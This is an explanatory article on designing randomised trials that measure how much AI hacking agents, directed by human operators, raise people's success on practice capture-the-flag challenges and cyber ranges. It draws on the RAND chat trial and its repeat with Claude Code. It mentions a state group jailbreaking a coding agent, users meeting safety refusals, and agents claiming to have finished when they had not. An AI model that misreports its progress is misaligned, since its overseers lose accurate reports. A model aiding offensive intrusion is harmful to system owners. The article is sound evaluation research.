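# Measuring uplift when human operators direct autonomous hacking agents

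## What uplift means once an AI agent does the hacking

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they would achieve without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, letting some of them use an AI system, and comparing how often each group succeeds. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who run such studies in fields including biological risk, software engineering, medicine and cybersecurity.

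In earlier hacking studies, the AI system was a chat assistant that answered questions and suggested commands, which a person then typed. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out actions itself, running commands and reading the results over many steps. The operator is the person who gives the agent its goal and may steer, approve or correct its work. A study of operators and agents still compares two success rates, but the person now contributes by directing the agent instead of typing commands.

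### Two success rates and a counterfactual

In symbols,

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI),

where P is the probability that someone from the population under study completes the task. Suppose that 20 percent of people finish an exercise unaided and 35 percent finish it with AI. The uplift is 15 percentage points, the percentage point being the unit for a gap between two percentages. One could also call this a 75 percent increase, or say that people with AI were 1.75 times as likely to succeed. The difference is the safer figure to lead with because it shows how many more people would succeed. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles the success rate and yields one extra success per hundred people.

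*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for such trials, collects several conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND, an American research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI institute defines the word in terms of harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between model versions, with no human in the comparison. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because it suggests a gain, and some trials find none. A negative uplift means that people did worse with the AI system.

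In the formula, P(success without AI) is hard to measure. Someone who has just solved an exercise with AI cannot then attempt it fresh without AI, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person on the same attempt. Every uplift figure therefore depends on an estimate of a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

Researchers usually get around this problem by randomly assigning who gets the AI system, so that the two groups are similar on average in skill, motivation, and traits that nobody recorded. They can then use the results of the group without AI to estimate how the other group would have done without it. If people chose for themselves, the keenest hackers might pick up the AI first, and their success would be due as much to keenness as to AI. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 randomised participants between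 at least two arms (the groups or conditions that a study compares). The median study had 110 participants.

Even a randomised study has to define "without AI". Some studies restrict the comparison group to internet search, while others allow human experts or other software. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared an unreleased model with existing public tools, in this case internet access. Comparing the model with an older chatbot would have measured a different quantity, also called uplift.

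Luck also affects success rates, so a study has to report how much of a gap luck could explain. A result is statistically significant when a gap at least that large would rarely occur if the AI made no difference. "Rarely" conventionally means less than one time in twenty, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at one in two hundred for novel causal claims. A result that is not significant does not show that uplift is zero, because the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. That may be the case for most of the estimates in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the randomised trial of chat assistants by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026).

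A 95 percent confidence interval is more informative. It comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of cases if the study were repeated many times. For the 15-point uplift above, a study with 40 people in each arm gives an interval of roughly −4 to 34 points, which leaves open both a slight harm and a very large gain. With 400 in each arm, the interval narrows to about 9 to 21. In the human study in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Participants with AI help on code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is significant by the usual convention, but it could be anywhere from about a sixth of a step to nearly two steps.

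### Practice targets

Most hacking studies use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The result is objective because a submitted flag is either right or wrong. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points according to difficulty. The challenges had never been published, so neither players nor AI models could have already seen the solutions.

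A cyber range is a larger environment, an isolated network that imitates a real one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such range, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network. The aim is to extract data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps that the range's designers group into 9 milestones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a 32-step corporate range and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

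Both ranges test an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. An attacker with a 90 percent chance at each of 32 independent steps, and no retries, would finish the chain about 3 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, the attacker would finish about half the time. Small gains at every step can therefore produce a large uplift in completed attacks, while a large gain on the early steps may produce none if everyone still fails at a later one. Scoring by milestones captures some of the partial progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

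### One exercise, three arrangements

Tang and colleagues ran a contest in which one challenge was a small program that asked for a password in a window and revealed the flag if the password was right. The puzzle ran on a practice machine and had no victim. A person and an AI system can divide the work of solving it in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who plans | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
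| Chat assistance | The person, with the assistant's suggestions | The person, typing each command | The person |
| Directed agent | The operator sets the goal; the agent picks the steps | The agent | The operator, at approval gates or on stepping in |
| Autonomous agent | The agent, from a fixed prompt | The agent | The agent, until the scoring system accepts or rejects a flag |

With chat assistance, the player describes the program and asks how to examine it. The assistant suggests a command, and the player types it, pastes back the output and asks what to do next. The player is nominally responsible for all the checking, but in the contest's chat logs, players typically returned a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1 percent of suggestions after review. The person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the logs and thought that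 players were in effect serving as an interface between the AI and the machine.

In the autonomous arrangement, the researchers gave an agent the same information as the players and let it work alone with a budget. The agent tried to run the program, but its sandbox, the isolated environment where it worked, had no display, so the window could not open. The agent used up its budget trying to fix the display problem instead of working on the puzzle.

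The agent's developers then tried the challenge again with a person watching, which Tang and colleagues call pair hacking. The operator told the agent to stop running the program and read its code. A firewall had blocked the agent from downloading a word list, so the operator supplied it by hand. The agent found the flag after the operator prompted it to look more widely through the code. These were interventions, operator actions that change what the agent does next. A more cautious set-up would add approval gates, where the agent must stop until the operator agrees.

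The developers solved two of the five challenges that their agent had failed alone. This is weak evidence for the value of an operator because the developers knew the product intimately, they worked on challenges the agent had already failed, and nobody tested the agent alone with the same number of extra attempts.

The agent in this story combined a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) points out that a model cannot test a system until someone connects it to its environment, which is the scaffold's job. The scaffold greatly affects performance. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one scaffold in the contest solved 12 of the 17 challenges and another solved 3.

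The arrangements overlap in practice. Happe describes a range of autonomy from looking things up in a chat window to overseeing a system that does the work, and argues that the interactive and autonomous approaches converge once the person's request becomes "hack system x". Many players in the contest had already come close to that with a chat assistant, pasting in a whole challenge and telling the assistant to solve it. Even so, the operator's role has changed. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, trace the change from PentestGPT, a 2023 system whose users typed the commands it proposed, to their own CAI, which runs the commands and keeps human oversight as an option. Because they build CAI, their figures for its speed over humans deserve some caution, but the change in roles does not depend on those figures. Competitors notice the change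 too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), an interview study of players and organisers, quotes Elmer, a cryptography player who accepts AI that finds information or explains a concept, because it only speeds up what a search engine did, but thinks agents ruin the competition.

### What supervision changes for measurement

In a trial of chat assistance, the treatment is access to advice, which participants must understand well enough to carry out. The trial therefore measures how much more a person of a given skill can do with advice. In a trial of directed agents, the treatment is an agent that does the hacking under the participant's supervision. A participant may succeed by typing one sentence and leaving the agent to work, or fail by interrupting a sound plan. Knowing how to hack still helps, but so does noticing when the agent is pursuing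 an approach that won't work.

The person may also be the weaker part of the pair. Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold on the contest's challenges with no operator. The best scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed second among the human teams. They concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held the human players back more than the model's reasoning did. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because each had up to three attempts per challenge, the reported score is the best of 12 combinations, and most of the players in the study were undergraduates. Early in 2026, TechInformed reported that the International AI Safety Report still separated AI that assists from AI that executes, and described agents losing track of long operations without human help. Agents have since taken over more of the execution. *AI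 agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent solved every challenge from RAND's chat trial in under an hour each, with a person stepping in mainly to deal with hung processes.

Suppose that novices solve a challenge 5 percent of the time unaided, an agent alone solves it 70 percent of the time, and novices directing the agent solve it 60 percent of the time. The uplift to novices is 55 points, which would alarm anyone worried about new attackers, but the novices also lowered the agent's success rate by 10 points. A trial that compared only unaided novices with novices directing the agent would miss that loss. If the agent always solves a challenge alone, an operator cannot raise the success rate, so any benefit must show up in time, cost or the number of agents that one person can keep working.

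The treatment is also harder to specify. Two operators with the same agent may differ in how often they look, what they approve and when they take over. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that existing reporting standards largely omit how much autonomy the AI had and how people accepted or altered its output. Researchers can still run randomised trials of such work. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts user-reported suspicious emails. Security analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many truly malicious emails per minute of analyst time as a control group. Bono works for Microsoft, and the analysts were defending a system rather than attacking one. Counting results per minute of human attention still suits any trial in which a machine does most of the work.

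### Who uses the answer

AI developers use uplift estimates to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, such as which requests it should refuse and who should have access to its strongest capabilities. The useful comparison is often with publicly available tools, because attackers have little reason to switch to a model that offers nothing more. Government institutes ask how risk is distributed across attackers of different skill, and UK AISI commissioned the RAND trial to study this. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models provide. Defenders want to know how many more people could attack them, and how persistently, so they can decide what to patch and how fast. This concern is already practical, since Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken its coding agent, as Just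 Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts.

One specialist Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users perform with an AI system today and how well they would perform a few years after its release, once they had learned to use it. A trial that hands agents to first-time operators measures today's performance. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs an estimate for operators who have had months of practice, so a single trial may not be enough.

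## Choosing which groups to compare

A trial with two groups can measure only one difference. Studies of directed agents need more, and a full design has four groups: people working alone, people advised by a chat assistant, people directing an agent, and the agent working unsupervised.

Participants in the alone arm have ordinary software and internet search. The chat arm adds an assistant to these tools, and the directed arm adds an agent instead. The autonomous arm has no participants, so each observation is one run of the agent.

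### The contrasts between arms

In this invented example, novices attempt a practice challenge within a fixed time. Five percent succeed alone, 15 percent with a chat assistant, and 60 percent when they direct an agent. Without an operator, the same agent succeeds in 40 percent of its runs.

| Contrast | Question | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Directed − alone | How much more can people do with an agent than unaided? | 60 − 5 = 55 |
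| Chat − alone | How much does advice add? | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Directed − chat | How much do people gain by handing over execution? | 60 − 15 = 45 |
| Directed − autonomous | How much does the operator add to the agent? | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Autonomous − alone | How far does the agent outperform an unaided person? | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| Autonomous − chat | How far does the agent outperform a person with advice? | 40 − 15 = 25 |

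A conventional two-arm trial would measure only the total uplift of 55 points. With four arms, researchers can split it in two ways. In one, people gain 10 points from advice and another 45 from handing execution to the agent. In the other, replacing the person with the agent adds 35 points, and bringing the person back as operator adds 20. Deciding how much of the uplift to credit to the operator requires a further rule, such as the Shapley division from game theory.

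These interpretations hold only if the arms being compared differ solely in the factor being measured. If the chat assistant runs on an older model than the agent does, part of the 45 points comes from the newer model. Attributing the 20 points to the operator assumes that the autonomous arm allows repeated runs, since an operator can restart a stuck agent. In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with no human and with rising levels of human participation, and found that more participation brought diminishing and sometimes negative returns.

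The right baseline depends on which tools attackers already use. If they use chat assistants, the alone arm describes conditions that no longer exist, and the 45-point gap between the directed and chat arms is a better estimate of what releasing an agent would change.

It is also hard to keep participants in the alone arm from using AI, because AI systems are easy to reach. Specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested giving the comparison group locked-down laptops, blocking sites on the network, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to cheating and researchers can drop their data. A study of agents needs similar controls on the chat arm, since a participant could open a coding agent in another window and would then belong in the directed arm.

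All six contrasts compare success rates on a single attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call a rise in the success rate efficacy uplift, and distinguish it from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better defended victims). The distinction matters for agents because running many at once can produce more successes even when each agent is less likely to succeed. In the invented example, an operator who closely supervises one agent averages 0.6 successes per round of attempts, while one who starts ten agents and leaves them unsupervised averages 4.

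### Synergy

People usually hope that a human and an AI system together will do better than either would separately. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy, and use "augmentation" for the weaker result in which the pair merely beats the human. Applied to agents,

synergy = P(directed) − max(P(alone), P(autonomous)),

where "max" means the larger of the two rates. In the invented example, synergy is 60 − 40 = 20 points, the same as the operator's contribution, because the agent alone beats the unaided novice. The two measures come apart when the person is stronger than the agent. Suppose that experts solve the challenge 50 percent of the time unaided and 60 percent of the time when they direct the agent. They still add 20 points to the agent, but synergy is only 10 points.

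Estimates of synergy can be slightly too low because researchers pick the better solo performer from measured success rates, which luck affects. If the person and the agent each had a true 40 percent chance of success and each made 97 attempts, the higher measured rate would be about 3 points too high on average, so synergy would look about 3 points too low. The problem disappears when the solo rates are far apart.

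Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before generative AI became common. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the paper converts each result to Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of the human or AI alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

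The result depended heavily on whether humans or the AI performed better alone. When humans were better, the combination beat humans alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. An earlier experiment that used the same design on different tasks shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent, an uplift of 14 points and a synergy of −4. At classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. The paper's suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

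Some mathematics supports that guess. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, which sets out formal conditions for synergy, cites an earlier proof that a combination rule based only on overall accuracy generally cannot produce it. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 73 percent of the time does best to accept every answer or none. To beat both the human alone and the AI alone, the pair needs clues about which answers are incorrect, so an operator has to notice which runs have gone wrong.

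The 2024 findings apply only partly to hacking agents. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and about 85 percent of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Directing an agent is more open-ended. For tasks in which participants created something, the pooled synergy was positive (0.19), but the interval included zero. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

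Newer work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided the labour, a factor that had made no significant difference in 2024, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could explain it. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

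Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about one in eleven, included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, we can't tell whether the person helped the AI or held it back.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that participants typically had one session, no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though both intervals included zero. No study randomly assigned feedback, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hacking exercises give feedback because the scoring system accepts or rejects each flag, so operators might learn faster than the people in these experiments did. But they might learn little from a long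 run that ends in a single rejection.

Given this record, it is generous to assume that novice operators contribute 20 points. The agent in the invented example is far stronger than the unaided novice, and the older experiments found losses in that situation. An operator can still help in ways those experiments didn't allow, such as supplying a file that a firewall blocked, as in Tang and colleagues' contest.

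*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a four-arm design in another field. It compares novices with internet search, novices with several AI models, the models alone, and experts with internet search. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 0.277, against 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for the experts. On a molecular biology test, however, novices with AI scored 0.253, while the best model alone scored 0.492.

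The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 0.278. Their gain over AI alone was 17 points against the average model but 7 points against the best one, so researchers should decide before the study which agent the autonomous arm will use. This result is also uncertain, because a few participants found questions from the test posted online in full, and the study's researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

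### How many participants

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. For two arms of equal size with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each arm is approximately

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power.

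For the operator's contribution, p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is 0.50. The first term is 1.96 × 0.707 = 1.386 and the second is 0.842 × 0.693 = 0.583. The square of their sum is 3.88, and dividing that by 0.20² = 0.04 gives about 97 per arm. The same formula gives about 11 per arm for total uplift (5 percent against 60 percent) and about 141 per arm for the effect of chat (5 percent against 15 percent).

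Total uplift takes relatively few people to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap between success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Success rates near 50 percent also vary more from sample to sample than rates near zero. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 141 people per arm if the rates are 5 and 15 percent, but about 388 if they are 50 and 60 percent. This makes it very hard to detect an operator's contribution of 10 points to a moderately good agent, even though those points may matter as much to a defender as 10 points from chat.

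A study with 11 people in each arm can easily find a significant 55-point total uplift. But with 11 attempts in each of the directed and autonomous arms, the chance of detecting the operator's 20-point contribution is only about 15 percent. Eleven is also slightly too few for total uplift, because the sample-size formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small groups. A standard correction raises the number to about 14.

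The stricter 0.005 significance threshold from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* raises the sample needed to measure the operator's contribution from 97 to about 165 in each arm. A study that tests all six contrasts also has six chances of a false positive, so researchers should specify in advance the one or two that matter most.

Researchers can recruit fewer operators by running the agent alone more often, since those runs need no participants. With enough runs to estimate the agent's 40 percent success rate precisely, they need only about 48 operators to detect the operators' 20-point contribution. The extra runs don't reduce the number of people needed to compare the human arms with each other. Without them, a study powered for every contrast in the table would need 379 people, with 141 each in the alone and chat arms and 97 in the directed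 arm. By comparison, the RAND trial of chat assistance had 157 people.

Some researchers doubt that statistical power is the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim to explain how people and AI systems work together, with detailed records of each participant, and that no objective method can fix an optimal sample size. The argument has merit for directed agents, because a dozen closely watched sessions may show how operators rescue or ruin a run. Those sessions would help in designing a larger trial, but they could not distinguish an operator who adds 20 points from one who adds nothing.

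### One condition or several

Testing each participant under several conditions lets researchers compare people with themselves, which removes differences in skill between people from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI on successive tasks. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, each worked in one condition, typically on one long task.

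The drawback of testing the same people with and without the agent is that learning carries over. A novice who watches an agent find a weakness in a website may recognise the same weakness when working alone on the next challenge. This raises the novice's unaided score and lowers the measured uplift. Randomising the order spreads this effect across conditions but doesn't remove it, because an hour of watching an agent probably teaches more about hacking than an hour of failing alone teaches about directing agents. A break between sessions doesn't help either, because people tend to remember useful tricks.

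For hacking studies, giving each person one condition and several challenges is usually the better compromise. Attempts by the same person resemble each other, so five attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt each by five people. If ρ is the correlation between a person's attempts and m is the number of attempts per person, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many attempts in total. With ρ = 0.3 and five challenges per person, the multiplier is 2.2, so the 97 independent attempts become about 213. That takes 43 people, fewer than half as many as with one attempt each. However, the result then depends on five particular challenges, and a different five might suit the agent better or worse.

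### Choosing the participants

Novices are the natural choice when researchers worry about new attackers, and experts when they worry about existing attackers becoming faster or more ambitious. Researchers cannot recruit criminals or state hackers, so they use students and security professionals instead, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers.

Experts succeed more often unaided than novices, so they have less room for total uplift, but they may add more as operators because they recognise a bad plan sooner. Detecting a difference in uplift between the groups takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a single uplift of the same size, because it requires comparing two differences. Operator contributions are simpler to compare because the autonomous arm is the same for both groups. The difference between expert and novice contributions is therefore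 the difference between their success rates in the directed arm.

Directing a hacking agent takes other skills besides hacking. In Tang and colleagues' contest, participants with little security knowledge but much experience of using AI scored competitively, while those with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The study was not randomised, and its 41 participants rated their own security knowledge. It measured AI experience by the number of security challenges that people said they had solved with AI, which partly reflects experience with security challenges. Still, the result fits evidence from outside security.

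Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and with a chat model. They used item response theory, which estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Estimating separate abilities for working alone and working with AI fitted the data better than estimating a single ability. People who were better at inferring what others think did better with the AI but not alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews these results, reports that people who gained more from AI on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on questions it could not. Copying the AI's answers would help only on questions it could solve, so the participants seem to have been doing something more. Answering questions with a chat model is very different from directing agents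 that attack a network, so the same people may not make good operators.

A trial should therefore measure both skills beforehand. Researchers could give every recruit a short unaided challenge and a short session directing an agent, then balance the arms on both scores. Otherwise chance may put the practised AI users in one arm, and a small study could mistake their skill for the effect of the agent. The groups should also receive enough training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which novices had four hours of training beforehand, and AI access did not improve completion of the main tasks. The paper suggests that effective use may take more prompting skill than that training gave.

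### Tasks that leave room for the operator

The 20-point contribution in the invented example is possible only because the agent fails 60 percent of the time. When an agent rarely fails, even a real improvement is hard to detect. Telling a 96 percent success rate from a 99 percent one takes about 424 attempts per arm. Researchers call this lack of room for improvement a ceiling effect. Agents now solve many published challenges on their own, so this effect is a serious risk for any exercise borrowed from an earlier chat study.

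Tasks can also be too hard. If almost everyone fails in every arm, the differences between arms shrink towards zero, as happened in the biology trial, where completion rates were low in both groups. The best tasks are ones the agent solves perhaps a third to two thirds of the time. Researchers can find these with pilot runs, but they must then run the autonomous arm again on the chosen tasks. An agent that failed a task in the pilot may have been unlucky, and it will do better on average the second time, even without an operator. Reusing the pilot results would wrongly attribute that improvement to the operator.

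Changing the outcome measure can also leave room for a difference between groups to show. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomised study run after agents came close to the maximum score on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published papers. The study compared people working with and without an agent, measuring how long reproduction took and how well people recovered when they got stuck. Both improved with the agent. The study had 20 papers and five participants, all of them co-authors, so expectations may have influenced the results. The researchers also had no answer key, so they could not check whether the faster reproductions were correct. A hacking study scored by flags avoids this problem because each flag can be checked.

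A four-arm study can also miss tasks that neither a person nor an agent could manage alone. If it included them, both solo arms would score zero, and any success in the directed arm would all be counted as synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis left out studies of such tasks because it required a score for each solo performer. One example in hacking might be a long intrusion in which the agent does the technical work and the operator supplies a login code or talks to an employee. Operators may matter most on these tasks, but a trial that uses only challenges the agent can already solve will exclude them.

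## The RAND trial of chat assistance and its repeat with agents

RAND gave the same hacking challenges to people with chat assistants and to an AI agent. Almost none of the people completed the harder challenges, while the agent solved them all. Sperisen and colleagues, who ran the agent, conclude that people with no hacking expertise could now do the same. That may be true, but their study included no novices.

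### The chat trial

UK AISI commissioned the chat trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 participants challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models through a chat interface, and the other half had no AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours.

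The main outcome was whether people finished each of three attack chains, which were series of questions leading to a complete attack. The uplift in completions was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

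Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, but helped them less with the rest of the attack. Early gains translate poorly into completed attacks. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an unaided novice passes the first half the time and each later stage 60 percent of the time. About 6 percent of novices would finish. Raising the pass rate for the first stage to 90 percent would bring that to about 12 percent. Raising the rate for each of the other four to 80 percent instead would bring it to about 20 percent. An agent that runs commands and fixes its own errors could help most in those later stages, where the chat assistants helped least.

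Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither ratio was statistically significant. Both also compare only the people who finished, a problem that a larger trial would not fix because AI may change who finishes.

In a hypothetical trial with ten novices in each arm and an eight-hour limit, only the two strongest finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, the two strongest finish in an hour and a half, and two weaker novices also finish, in three hours. The average among finishers falls from 4 hours to 2.25, a ratio of 1.8, although AI made the strongest novices 2.7 times faster. Researchers can avoid this distortion by counting everyone and recording the full eight hours for anyone who doesn't finish. The average then falls from 7.2 hours to 5.7, a modest saving.

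Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer because of its safety rules. Of those, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups, which is a fifth of the AI group, or roughly 16 people. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards in place. An attacker who knew how to get around the refusals, or who used a model without safeguards, might have gained more.

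Measuring how much refusals hindered participants would require another arm with the same models and the safeguards switched off. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would not measure this, because people who got further into an attack probably asked more explicit questions and so met more refusals.

### What "not significant" leaves open

The trial's 157 participants form small groups once researchers divide them by skill. If half were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. If 20 percent of unaided novices and 38 percent of novices with AI finished the easiest chain, the 95 percent confidence interval for that 18-point uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the completion rate.

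With those numbers, a trial would detect a true 18-point uplift only about 42 percent of the time. By the standard sample-size formula, reaching the customary 80 percent would take about 99 novices per arm, more people in total than RAND had across all skill levels. Reliably detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent among technical participants would take more than 1,500 people per arm. Even with an excellent trial, Aguirre and colleagues would have had little chance of confirming effects of this size.

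The comparison between skill levels is even weaker. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between less skilled people and experts. The two uplifts on the easiest chain differ by 13 points. With 39 people per arm at each skill level, and the same assumed completion rates, the interval around that difference would run from about −17 to 43 points. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain, which would produce the same pattern even if AI were equally useful to both groups.

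The harder chains are better evidence about uplift because almost everyone failed them. If 78 people with AI attempted a chain and none finished, the true success rate is very unlikely to be above 4 percent. So the trial gives fairly good evidence that 2025 chat assistants raised success on those chains by at most a few percentage points for people like the participants working for eight hours. Even that could matter to a defender, because among 10,000 would-be attackers, a rise from 1 percent to 4 percent means 300 more successful attacks.

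A biology trial of almost the same size had the same difficulty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, and 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the full workflow, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about three times in four. Assuming the participants were split evenly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 6 percentage points. That rules out a large uplift in percentage points, but AI could still have nearly doubled the comparison group's completion rate.

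RAND found that novices with AI completed the easiest chain more often, did better on early questions and finished faster. These consistent results are some reason to believe in a real but modest uplift. But they all come from the same participants, so if chance had put stronger novices in the AI arm, that arm would have done better on every measure.

### The repeat with Claude Code

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to get past commands that had stalled.

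The challenges hadn't changed, so the repeat is strong evidence that AI systems had improved greatly at this kind of work. But a handful of successes is too few to establish a success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 40 percent would solve three chains in three attempts about 6 percent of the time.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on a target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a security finding, since an agent might exploit a system that someone else had broken into and the owner had only partly repaired. Trials need a fresh copy of the target for every attempt for the same reason. Files or ways in left by earlier attempts would make later ones look faster and cheaper than they would on a clean system, and a novice could inherit the previous participant's work.

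### Whether novices could do the same

Sperisen and colleagues write that users without any expertise can now solve all of these challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code. They argue that a novice could have typed the prompts because they required no expertise. Installing the software may deter some people, but a chatbot can guide them through it.

This is plausible, and the gap between almost no completions and all of them is so wide that novices could be much worse operators than RAND's researchers and still far outperform the chat group. But the second study also used newer models, replaced the chat interface with an agent, and had researchers operate it instead of recruited participants. Whether novices can carry out these attacks today depends on whether they can operate the newer system, so answering that question doesn't require separating the effect of the model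 from that of the agent. Measuring what agents add to chat assistance does require it, and a factorial design can separate the two by varying model and interface independently.

The operator matters more than the simple prompts suggest. The researchers had already run a trial on these challenges, so they knew that solutions existed and roughly what success looked like. When a process hung, they recognised the problem and knew that a nudge would help. A novice might conclude from the same frozen screen that the attack had failed, or wait an hour for it to move. Novices might also accept the agent's claim to have finished when it hadn't, or give up after a refusal. Avoiding these mistakes takes little skill, and many novices would probably manage it, but RAND did not measure how many.

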